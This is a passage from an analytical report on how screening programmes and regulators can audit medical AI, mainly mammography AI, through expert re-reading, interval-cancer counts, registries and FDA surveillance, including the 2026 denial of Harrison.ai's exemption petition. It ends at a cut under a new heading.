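The calculation assumes that reviewers apply the same standard throughout. Telling the Norwegian radiologists the diagnosis nearly doubled the share of cases they classified as misses, and in an audit, such a shift would look like a decline in the AI's performance. A programme could detect this by mixing in old cases with settled verdicts and checking that reviewers still classify them the same way.

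### Letting another AI do the sorting

AI is an attractive reviewer because it has no hindsight bias if it isn't given data on who developed cancer. AI scores also follow the radiologists' categories. In the Swedish series, the median risk score was 6.7 out of 10 for invisible tumours, 9.0 for faint ones and 9.7 for plain misses. In the Swiss review, a different AI gave average scores of 23 out of 100 to mammograms where the radiologists saw nothing and 54 to the potentially missed cancers.

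But the AI has trouble telling errors from excusable misses, the distinction that matters most. At the American hospital, it flagged 90% of reading errors, 89% of cancers with faint signs that the radiologists thought a reader should have acted on, and 72% of cancers with signs too slight to act on. A review based on its flags would treat many excusable misses as errors.

A high score can also be right by accident. Moshina and colleagues compared the AI's marks with the site of the tumour in 27 cases and found 11 marks in the wrong place. In Subelack and colleagues' study, the AI gave scores of 50 or more to 13.4% of the cancers that radiologists could not see, and to the same share of women without cancer. They cite the first figure to suggest that their AI adds something, but because the two shares are the same, those high scores may have had nothing to do with the tumours.

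An AI cannot review the cases it cleared, because a second run would give them the same low scores and classify every miss as invisible. In Moshina and colleagues' series, 19 of the 46 cancers had scores of 7 or below, the range that the AI strategy in AITIC would have left unread. The radiologists considered one of those 19 an obvious miss and saw at least faint signs in another six.

A second AI from another developer would catch some of these, but different models can miss the same problems, as the brain-scan monitor showed. A programme would have to compare the second AI with expert readers to find out how often it sorts cases correctly. The programme could reasonably use the second AI to pick out cases for radiologists to look at first, which would reduce their work, though they would still be needed.

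### Causes, remedies and explanations

If interval cancers rise and no one reads the cases, a screening programme can switch the AI off but may not know how to fix it. In the Swiss review, for 15 of the 37 potentially missed cancers, the original screen had led to further tests, including some biopsies. If those tests targeted the tumour that was later diagnosed, the fault lay in the follow-up, and retraining an image-reading AI would not have helped. The reviewers could not confirm that the tests had targeted the same tumour because they did not have the images taken at diagnosis.

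Case review can mislead about causes too. Southern Trust's *SHSCT Summary Learning Report November 2025* (2025) concerns 12 women in Northern Ireland whose cervical smears had been wrongly reported as negative. A few screeners made a disproportionate number of the errors, but they had also read up to three times as many slides as their colleagues. The reviewers needed error rates as well as cases to judge whether these screeners were less accurate than the others.

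Patients also have a claim to an explanation. Under the English guidance *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, any woman with an interval cancer can ask what the review of her mammogram found. If the cancer was obvious, the screening service must write to her and offer to share the findings. She can then meet a specialist nurse and a doctor who was not involved in the original reading, and they should discuss openly whether anyone could have found the cancer earlier.

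The trend in interval cancer rates cannot show whether a particular woman's tumour was visible on her mammogram. The tumour may have been obvious even if the rate is within its normal limits, and a rate above those limits does not mean anyone could have seen it. If an AI cleared her mammogram, the reviewer may be the first person to look at it.

### Keeping readers who can do the review

Expert review also depends on experts keeping their skills while AI does more of the work. The best-known evidence that they may lose them comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

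In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. Afterwards, the centres still did some colonoscopies without it, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

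The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The before-and-after comparison was not randomised. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The detection rate in examinations that used AI was 25.3%, lower than before the centres introduced it. Since trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, this suggests that the patients or the workload had also changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop lasts.

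The study is therefore a reason for concern rather than proof, and its findings may not apply to radiologists, who study still images and can take a second look. But a screening programme that leaves AI-cleared cases unread goes further than the Polish centres did in one respect, because its radiologists would stop seeing most normal mammograms, while the Polish doctors still examined every patient.

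The English categories for reviewing interval cancers depend on what a competent reader would have recalled. Radiologists who rarely read without AI may come to treat a tumour as obvious only if the software would have marked it. They could then count fewer plain misses even though the AI was missing as many cancers as before.

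## Do regulators and hospitals collect the outcomes this would need?

Auditing an AI by its outcomes requires someone to record its answer for each patient, find out what happened to the patient later, and pay for the work. European screening programmes already do much of this for breast cancer. Medical device regulators mostly wait for someone to report a problem. That weakness became important in 2026, when the FDA had to decide whether monitoring after sale could replace some of its checks before sale.

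### The Harrison.ai petition

Most companies that want to sell radiology AI in the United States need a 510(k) clearance from the FDA, which requires showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA to make this step optional for experienced makers of software that detects abnormalities, helps diagnose them or sorts scans by urgency. Under the terms Carey describes in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a maker with one FDA clearance for a detection or diagnosis tool could launch others without submitting them for review. A clearance for sorting software would count only towards more sorting software. In return, makers would monitor their products after sale.

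The petition concerned review before sale, not the removal of radiologists. Makers could have sold the exempted tools only to sites with a training programme, and the main users would still have been people qualified to read the images unaided. The dispute is therefore only indirect evidence about leaving cases unread by a radiologist, but it does show how far the FDA trusts monitoring to replace another safeguard, even when a radiologist is still involved.

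Harrison.ai argued that slow review also harms patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. It wants to sell systems that check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, but its nine FDA clearances together cover 13 uses. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that two other makers, Lunit and Quibim, supported the petition. All three companies have products to sell, but patients are still worse off when a useful tool arrives years late.

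The American College of Radiology (2026) neither backed the petition nor rejected it outright. If the FDA granted it, the College wanted much stronger conditions, including these:

- Makers would have to take part in an independent national registry, and could sell only to sites that had agreed by contract to supply it with data for as long as they used the device.
- Summaries of each maker's monitoring plan and results would be public.
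- The FDA would audit makers' monitoring, choosing some at random and others by risk.
- A maker's earlier clearance would have to be for the same type of device, using comparable technology on a similar kind of scan.

The College named its own registry, Assess-AI, as an example of a suitable one, so it had an interest in the outcome as well.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition, arguing mainly that radiology AI can fail without an obvious breakdown, by missing findings or delaying diagnoses, and that surveillance after sale is too undeveloped to catch this. It also doubted that makers could monitor themselves, because a hospital may run several companies' tools at once and no single company sees how they interact. It wanted both makers and users to report problems directly to the FDA. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations,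 said that the existing review was filtering out poor algorithms. One maker, RevealDx, also opposed the petition, partly because nobody has established how well surveillance after sale works for these products.

On April 1, 2026, the FDA refused a petition for 510(k) exemptions for radiology AI. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes and summarises the agency's 16-page letter. The petition had claimed that radiologists would readily notice a change in the software's performance from the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that a patient's true disease state may still be unknown when a wrong output leads to a misdiagnosis. It added that in breast screening, a doctor cannot definitively tell the software's true alarms from its false ones without a biopsy.

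This is a good argument against relying on outcomes alone, since the outcome arrives after the harm, and also against relying on a radiologist's judgment, since the radiologist doesn't know the true disease state either. It supports testing software before sale on cases where the right answer is already known. The FDA's example also concerns false alarms, where a biopsy shows whether cancer is present. Missed cancers are harder to identify because women who get an all-clear rarely have a biopsy, a problem known as verification bias.

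The FDA also objected that each maker would judge the risk of its own device and choose a monitoring plan to match, and that the agency would have no mechanism to evaluate the plan. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency thought the law did not allow the exemption.

Over several years, the FDA put every submission under one product code on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those makers already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA took this to show that success with one product doesn't guarantee proper testing of the next, while Harrison.ai thinks it shows that the FDA's demands should be reviewed. The figure fits either reading. Data on how the tools performed once on sale would help to settle the question, but there is very little of it.

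As an alternative, the FDA suggested predetermined change control plans. A maker describes future changes to its software, and how it will test them, in its original submission. It can then make those changes without another submission. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 16.7% of the AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 were reported to have such a plan. The plans cover changes that the maker intends and are not designed to reveal a decline in performance that begins when a hospital buys new X-ray machines.

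### Why a missed cancer seldom becomes an incident report

The FDA's main record of harm from medical devices is MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched it for reports on 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023 and found 943. A blood glucose meter and a system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. The paper also says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, and others have repeated this figure. But the 98% figure doesn't fit the paper's own breakdown, in which the four most-reported product types make up 82%.

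Harrison.ai's petition covered six FDA product codes, including those for software that looks for signs of cancer. Only one of the six, for sorting software, appears in that breakdown, with two reports. It is hard to believe these tools made so few harmful errors in all that time. In the AITIC trial alone, radiologists found 11 cancers among the examinations the AI had scored as low risk.

A missed cancer is recorded in the database only if somebody looks up the patient's old mammogram, learns that an AI processed it, and suspects that the AI contributed to the miss. This is harder because the patient may not find the tumour for 18 months, and may then go to a different hospital.

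Makers must report an event only if it involves a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. But it is often unclear whether a wrong answer from an AI is a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of an AI that tells a healthy patient he has an 80% chance of disease. The prediction may still be well calibrated. Showing that it isn't would take results from many patients, and an incident report describes only one.

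Finally, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026), a legal analysis, points out that individual doctors and patients have no direct legal duty to file device reports, and that hospitals don't have to tell the FDA about malfunctions. Makers submit almost 97% of all device reports, but they are unlikely to hear about a missed tumour unless a hospital tells them. Radiologists who notice the AI's mistake at the time seldom report it. The American College of Radiology says they usually just put their own conclusion in the patient's report.

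Some false all-clears are reported. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans, and later developed serious chest pain. A further scan showed that the first result was wrong, and HeartFlow reported the case as an injury. Its investigation blamed a human analyst instead of the software. The report was worth making, but anyone judging the AI by the number of injuries would have counted this one against it.

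The reports that do arrive often lack basic details. All 943 lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. Two reports recorded a death, but the evidence did not connect either death to the device. The database also does not record how often each device was used, so analysts cannot calculate an event rate from the reports. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two products with the most reports may simply have makers who are unusually conscientious about reporting.

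Price argues more broadly that MAUDE would contain only a fraction of what an audit needs even if everyone followed the rules. It is meant to record individual failures, but outcome-based monitoring requires results for every case, including the ones that went well.

### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than a report, because somebody has decided that the device needs correcting or removing. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers publish in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices.

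Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 with no reports. Unless the search missed some reports, about half the recalls must have started with something other than a public record of a problem. That is mildly reassuring because it suggests faults can be found in other ways, but it also means that a lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched devices to recalls differently and counted 60 recalled devices out of 950. Those 60 had 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors, so recalls do sometimes deal with wrong answers. But 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, too soon for two-year interval cancer figures for the product as sold to have played any part. The recall system evidently catches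 some faults that show up quickly, but we cannot tell from these studies how many slower ones it misses.

Both studies also found more recalls among devices with no reported clinical testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The link remained strong after statistical adjustment in Lee and colleagues' analysis but was weak and uncertain in Ren and colleagues'. If the link is real, it supports the FDA's preference for evidence before sale.

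According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, AI devices have lower rates of reported harm and recall than other devices that reach the market by the same route. The AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to see, and these data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues, who want statistical monitoring to become standard, write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They took the figure from a review by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, available as a 2024 preprint titled *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*. The researchers read the public FDA summaries of 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 62 of the summaries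 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

A company can monitor its product without mentioning it in a public summary, and the American College of Radiology says that many do, under the FDA's rules on quality management. So the share of makers with some monitoring plan is probably well above 9%. The share that follows patients until their outcomes are known could easily be below 9%, since a surveillance study may instead track complaints, technical failures or agreement with radiologists.

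Few makers measured outcomes before sale either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) gives its main finding in its title. The three devices were tested before clearance on whether they improve patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. For nearly all the others, an auditor starting to count outcomes today would have no earlier figure from the maker for comparison.

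### What regulators ask for

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of medical AI in real use. According to Newberger's *Request for Comments* (2025), the agency wanted current, practical methods, including ways to detect changes in an AI's inputs and outputs. Price reports that it also asked how to combine human and automated monitoring, and how to use clinical outcomes when updating a model. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists expert review among the monitoring methods the agency asked about.

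The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* was for discussion only and proposed no policy, and comments closed on December 1, 2025. Four months later, the FDA denied Harrison.ai's exemption request, partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The US government is also funding research on the problem through ARPA-H, its agency for ambitious health research. ARPA-H's PRECISE-AI programme aims to develop tools that detect when a clinical AI's performance has slipped and then correct it. Such tools still need right answers to check the AI against, and Price quotes the World Health Organization's warning that collecting and labelling those data will take "significant investment".

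European law imposes broader duties. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. They must also collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems last. Hospitals must monitor the systems and tell the maker about risks. As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the duties would not apply directly.

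Neither duty settles whether to use outcomes or expert review. The Act's human oversight duty requires that competent people be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, but it does not clearly require a radiologist to read every scan. The monitoring duty covers performance data in general, so a maker might meet it by comparing its AI with radiologists' reports, without learning which patients developed cancer.

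Stricter rules on the surveillance of medical devices took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. Makers must run a surveillance system for each product and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency within 15 days instead of 30. This speeds up reports of incidents that makers know about, but a missed tumour that nobody has connected to the AI would still go unreported.

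### Who pays, and who would rather not know

The information needed to judge whether an AI was right to clear a mammogram is usually scattered. The hospital has the image and may have kept the AI's score. The maker knows what changed between software versions. A cancer registry, or another hospital, has the diagnosis. Whoever links these records bears the cost, but every hospital that uses the same product benefits.

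American hospitals get little help with that cost. The American College of Radiology says that radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large institutions may be able to absorb the expense, but most practices, especially small ones, have to trust the maker's assurances. According to Price, hospitals with less money may be unable to monitor performance, and even those with enough may have no reason to. Hospitals also gain nothing in particular from sharing their findings.

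Makers of specialist AI have mixed incentives to track outcomes. A company that follows patients for two years will find missed cancers. It may then have to report them, defend lawsuits or recall the product, while a rival that doesn't follow patients keeps a clean record. As long as follow-up is voluntary and reports omit how many cases the system handled, the more careful company can appear to have the worse product.

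Coleman and Pencina (2025) are more hopeful about makers. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, they argue that companies have strong reasons to join a voluntary scheme, because an undetected fault can lead to lawsuits and ruin their reputation. American law often shields a device maker if it told the doctor about the risks and the doctor chose to use the device. Coleman and Pencina think this protection would not cover complex AI whose risks a doctor cannot fully assess. The threat of lawsuits may well encourage companies to prevent harm, but it can also discourage them from recording it. A voluntary scheme will probably attract the makers who expect good results.

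Their proposal is designed to use few resources. They would concentrate on devices that could do real harm and can give different outputs for the same input. Some of these devices would be retested on the maker's original test, at longer and longer intervals if the results stayed stable. For the rest, hospitals' record systems would collect errors and bad outcomes, and a shared registry would compare hospitals that use the same device. The FDA would set goals but leave the daily work to hospitals, makers and technology companies, because it lacks the staff to expand surveillance much itself.

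Finding rare errors requires a registry that pools outcomes across hospitals, and targeting makes sense when money is short, but the proposed target is wrong for breast screening. If a maker has locked its software, the same mammogram gets the same score every time, so the device would seem to fall outside the scheme even if it consistently missed one kind of tumour. Repeating the original test would not help much either. Google's system would have passed it on the old images while recalling far too many women at the two London services.

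Assess-AI is the closest thing American radiology has to a shared registry. The American College of Radiology calls it the first large-scale quality registry for monitoring AI performance. Sites can compare their AI's results with national benchmarks, so a badly installed product should stand out. But the registry checks the AI against radiologists' reports, so it could not cover cases that the AI cleared and nobody read.

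Price wants any new system to collect successes as well as failures, so that hospitals can learn where an AI works well and improve on it. A record of every case would also give auditors the denominator that MAUDE lacks. For breast screening, each record would need to include the AI's score, the software version and the threshold in use that day, and be linked to a cancer registry for at least one screening interval. A European programme could add the score, version and threshold to data it already keeps. An American hospital would also have to arrange the registry link, which nobody currently pays it to do.

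## How much expert review is enough if outcomes are tracked too?

A screening programme linked to a cancer registry can count interval cancers using almost none of its radiologists' time. The case for also paying radiologists to re-read mammograms that its AI has cleared depends largely on how much sooner this would reveal a fault in the AI than the count alone.

### Two audits of the same fault

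Suppose that radiologists who re-read AI-cleared mammograms would normally find 0.26 missed cancers per 1,000, the rate at which Danish radiologists found cancers in low-risk examinations. A fault then doubles the rate to 0.52. With a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the sample-size method used earlier can be written as

*n* = 1.545 ÷ (√*b* − √*a*)²

where *a* is the normal rate per case and *b* is the rate with the fault.

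1. For re-reading, √0.00052 − √0.00026 is 0.00668, so *n* is about 35,000 cleared cases. Radiologists would expect to find 9 missed cancers among them normally and 18 with the fault.
2. For interval cancers, assume a normal rate of 1 per 1,000 cleared cases, which includes the 0.26 that a reader would have seen. If every visible miss surfaces before the next screen, the fault raises the rate to 1.26. Then √0.00126 − √0.00100 is 0.00387, and *n* is about 103,000. Analysts would expect 103 interval cancers normally and 130 with the fault.

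If only half the visible misses surfaced, the second figure would be about 390,000.

Re-reading therefore needs about a third as many cases, and the result is ready when the radiologists finish, without two years of follow-up. But 35,000 readings would take between 580 and 1,750 hours, using Vejborg's figure of one to three minutes per reading. The radiologists would also call back about 140 women, most of them healthy, at the Danish recall rate for low-risk women. Vejborg estimates that the tests for one recalled woman take as much work as 30 to 50 readings, so the recalls would add the equivalent of 4,200 to 7,000 readings.

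A programme could save time by re-reading a random sample. The table assumes that the AI clears 65,000 examinations a year.

| Audit | Readings per year | Time to detect a doubling of misses | Time to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-read every cleared case | 65,000 | 6 months | 1 week |
| Re-read a random 10% | 6,500 | 5.3 years | 10 weeks |
| Re-read a random 1% | 650 | 53 years | 2 years |
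| Count interval cancers only | 0 | 3.6 years | Just over 2 years |

Re-reading a 10% sample takes longer to detect a doubling than counting interval cancers does. To match the count's speed, radiologists would have to re-read about 15% of cleared cases, and more if analysts counted the cancers as soon as doctors diagnosed them. But if only half the visible misses surfaced, the count would take about eight years, which is longer than the 10% sample would take.

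Reviewing a small random sample protects well against a gross failure, such as a badly installed update, but poorly against a moderate decline. American cervical screening has long relied on this kind of sampling. *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears* (1999) describes a federal rule that laboratories re-screen 10% of negative smears, choosing some at random and others from women at higher risk.

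### Choosing which cases to re-read

Radiologists could spend more of their time on cleared cases with higher risk scores, but the gain may be small. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, which covers 99,489 Norwegian women, examinations scoring 1 to 5 contained 15 cancers that radiologists had found, or 0.27 per 1,000. Examinations scoring 6 or 7 contained six such cancers, or 0.39 per 1,000. Reading only examinations that scored 6 or 7 would find about a third more cancers per hour than reading a random sample of all examinations scoring up to 7.

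*Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* reports more hopeful results, with no cancers among the 1,829 examinations scoring 1 or 2 and seven among the roughly 3,200 scoring 3 to 5. Radiologists considered six of the seven clearly visible, so a radiologist re-reading those examinations would have had a good chance of catching them. But seven cancers are too few to justify skipping review of the lowest-scoring examinations.

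Uneven sampling also requires weights. If radiologists re-read half of the mammograms the AI scored 6 or 7 but only a twentieth of the rest, each miss found in the first group stands for 2 misses and each one in the second for 20. Finding three in the first group and one in the second gives an estimate of 26 misses, 20 of which come from a single mammogram. Because the sampling depends on the scores of the AI under audit, a fault that gave obvious tumours a score of 1 would put them in the group reviewed least, so some of the sample has to stay random.

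Disagreement with other models is a more independent guide to which cases need review. In Fang and colleagues' study of brain scans, the main product called 2,076 scans normal but missed bleeds in 532 of them. (The paper doesn't say whether its "positive" and "negative" counts refer to the product's answers or the truth, but only the first fits its accuracy figures.) At least one of the five monitoring models disagreed with the product on 1,112 of these scans, including 415 of those with missed bleeds. A hospital that reviewed only these disputed scans would therefore have read 54% of the scans called normal and found 78% of the missed bleeds. It would not have reviewed the other 117. The gain would be smaller in screening, where disease is much rarer.

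Dolin and colleagues discuss a more general version, in which a formula ranks cases by how much an expert's answer would add and experts label the top ones first. Many such formulas give high ranks to cases where models are uncertain or disagree. Ranking by uncertainty tends to miss cases where an AI is confidently wrong. Dolin and colleagues cite work showing that choosing cases carefully can make a test more powerful without invalidating its false-alarm rate, but they still list the shortage of labels as an open problem.

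They also want monitors to decide in advance how large a decline is tolerable. When errors are rare, detecting a decline beyond that limit can take many readings. A programme that would tolerate up to 0.40 visible misses per 1,000, for example, would need nearly 200,000 readings to show reliably that a rate of 0.52 was over the limit.

### An audit of eye screening in India

Random re-reading works much better when disease is common. Aravind Eye Hospitals in southern India has used ARDA, an AI from Google and its sister company Verily, to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of specialists' checks on a small part of ARDA's work.

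From 2019 to mid-2023, about once a quarter, the team randomly sampled roughly 400 images from all the sites using the software. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20, all certified in the United States, graded each image. The published results cover 4,537 Aravind patients with one image each, less than 1% of those screened.

Among the images clear enough to grade, the AI correctly identified 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases, the most advanced stages, with a specificity of 96.4%. It rated four patients with advanced disease as moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so everyone in the sample with advanced retinopathy was referred. The AI did slightly worse on a broader category that included diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, and 3.7% of patients in that category were not referred.

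The specialists found 146 patients with advanced retinopathy. In breast screening, with about 6 detectable cancers per 1,000 women, finding 146 cancers would take about 24,000 examinations. Even with 146 patients, finding no missed referrals is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%, by the rule of three. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with advanced disease, so it could have missed up to about 450 others.

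The audit is better evidence of average performance than of any recent change, because it found only about eight advanced cases per quarter. It also excluded images that the three graders could not agree on, which were probably among the hardest. The graders identified macular oedema from deposits visible in photographs, although the paper acknowledges that a retinal scan called optical coherence tomography is better. Both the AI and the specialists could miss swelling that left no sign in the photograph. The study also did not track patients' sight.

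Several of the paper's authors work for Google or Verily. The paper calls this kind of monitoring costly but recommends that all makers publish the results, and it reports more than most makers have.

### Letting outcomes choose the cases

Reviewing only interval cancers, as England does, takes the least expert time. In the worked example, detecting a doubling of visible misses this way would again require 35,000 cleared cases, but only about 35 of them would normally become interval cancers, or 44 if visible misses doubled. Having two reviewers read each of these cancers would take fewer than 90 readings. If only half the visible misses surfaced as interval cancers, the programme would need about 69,000 cleared cases and at most 160 readings.

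The drawback is the wait, which can last much longer than the screening interval. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes an audit of Polish cervical smears from 2010 to 2013. Out of more than 3 million smears, the auditors identified 613 apparent false negatives and chose 1,226 other slides to mix in to blind the reviewers. The audit did not take place until 2018–2021, and some laboratories refused or were unable to hand over slides. The final analysis covered only 374 of the 613. Digital mammograms should be easier to retrieve, and a programme can review cases regularly. Slovenia's breast screening programme does so every six months, according to *Quality assured implementation of the Slovenian breast cancer screening programme*.

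A random re-reading might also find missed tumours that never become interval cancers.

### Keeping some double reading

A permanent control group, in which radiologists double-read a random tenth of examinations without AI, would take many years to reveal a rise in interval cancers. But if the AI also scores these mammograms without showing the radiologists its results, their readings will reveal cancers in examinations the AI would have cleared. With 100,000 examinations a year, the AI would have cleared about 6,500 of the 10,000 in the control group, as many as in the 10% sample. Reading those 6,500 twice would take 13,000 readings.

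This design costs more but gives a better comparison. The radiologists see a normal mix of cases, so they don't know which ones the AI rated safe. Their overall detection rate also helps to show whether the women being screened have changed. If women start waiting longer between screens, as they did in Denmark, visible misses may rise even though the AI is no worse, but the number of cancers found in the double-read group should also rise. The design still can't reveal a tumour that the AI and both radiologists overlook, unless someone follows up the women.

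Experts who see the AI's answers may become less independent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined scans for blood clots in the lungs. When the AI reported a clot, radiologists initially disagreed in nearly 30% of cases, but by the second year this had fallen to about 13%. The study leaves several explanations open, and the radiologists may have learned from the AI or come to defer to it. If they were deferring, an audit based on their disagreements would make the AI appear to improve when it had not. This is less direct evidence about all-clears, because the large fall was in cases where the AI had reported a clot.

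### Testing the reviewers with known cases

Re-reading can itself have a very high error rate. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, say that most American laboratories used re-screening to report sensitivities well above 95% for cervical smears, while large blinded studies estimated the true figure at around 80%. In an earlier trial, re-screening caught only 30% of missed smears at the mildest threshold of abnormality and none at higher thresholds. If radiologists auditing an AI found only 30% of what the Danish radiologists found, detecting the doubling would take about 115,000 readings instead of 35,000.

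Auditors can correct for the abnormalities reviewers miss if they know how often reviewers miss them. At Renshaw and colleagues' laboratory in Montreal, one screener looked at each routine smear for 45 to 90 seconds, then another examined it fully without knowing the first screener's verdict. The laboratory measured the quick look's sensitivity by the share of abnormal smears it caught. If the quick look caught half of them and suggested that full screening missed 6%, the corrected miss rate would be 12%. The laboratory's corrected sensitivity was 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next.

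Mammography auditors can do something similar by adding known cancers to radiologists' daily work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to routine reading at an American hospital over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, they missed 12% on average. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

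Half the laboratory cases had cancer, compared with about 1% of those in the clinic, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The radiologists also knew they were in a study, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But radiologists re-reading only AI-cleared cases would find a visible cancer in about one of every 3,800 mammograms, so they could be even more likely to miss one. Adding mammograms with known cancers to the cases they review would measure how often they miss cancers and also make cancers less rare.

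Evans and colleagues propose the method for routine audits. Organising it took a lot of work because the team had to invent patient identities and keep the test cases out of official records.

Airports already test security officers on a large scale by having X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags and recording whether the officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per officer were enough for a rough comparison between officers, as long as the average detection rate was below 90%. For decisions that affect an individual officer, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard, which took 159 to 324 tests.

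Officers who did better on the inserted images were also better at catching people whom the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. But officers detected the inserted images at a higher rate than the items in those covert tests, perhaps because some images look artificial. Their detection rate for the images also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images.

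Inserting enough test cases is harder in breast screening. The airport added threats to 2.9% of bags. A radiologist who reads 5,000 cases a year would take two years to see 100 inserted cancers if they made up 1% of those cases.

An AI can take such tests too. British screening readers must regularly read sets of 60 cases with known results under the PERFORMS scheme. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, funded by the AI company Lunit, tested an AI on 600 of these cases. Repeating such a test could expose a faulty update or a wrong setting. It wouldn't reveal problems with images from a new X-ray machine unless the set included some, and the set can only contain cancers that somebody has already found.

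### Mistakes that experts and AI share

All the expert checks so far require an expert to see the tumour, so they cannot show how many cancers both the AI and the experts overlook. That number can be large. Of the 1,254 cancers in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 89 were in examinations that the AI had scored from 1 to 5. Radiologists had found 15 of those at screening. The other 74 were interval cancers, which two radiologists had also passed. The study over-represented cancer cases, so these counts do not give a rate per 1,000 women.

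Using an AI whose weaknesses differ from the readers' helps only partly. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI with the first readers in 249,402 Danish screenings, which were followed by about 557 interval cancers. At the more sensitive of two settings, the AI flagged 126 of the screenings that preceded these cancers, and the first readers flagged 39. Together they flagged at most 165, so at least 392, or 70%, were missed by both.

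Many of these tumours were probably invisible at the time, but others may belong to a type that radiologists have never learned to recognise. A cluster of similar interval cancers would give researchers a reason to look for signs that everyone had overlooked.

A different kind of test can sometimes reveal shared misses before symptoms do. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* includes 18 interval cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. The AI had marked the right place in only three. Doctors found nine of the 18 through extra MRI scans for women at high risk, eight because someone could feel a lump, and one by chance on a chest scan. The sample is small and unusual, but it suggests that offering MRI to some women whose mammograms the AI cleared could reveal misses that re-reading the mammograms cannot. MRI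 also finds cancers that were never visible on the mammogram, so experts would still have to separate these from the misses.

### How much reading keeps experts competent

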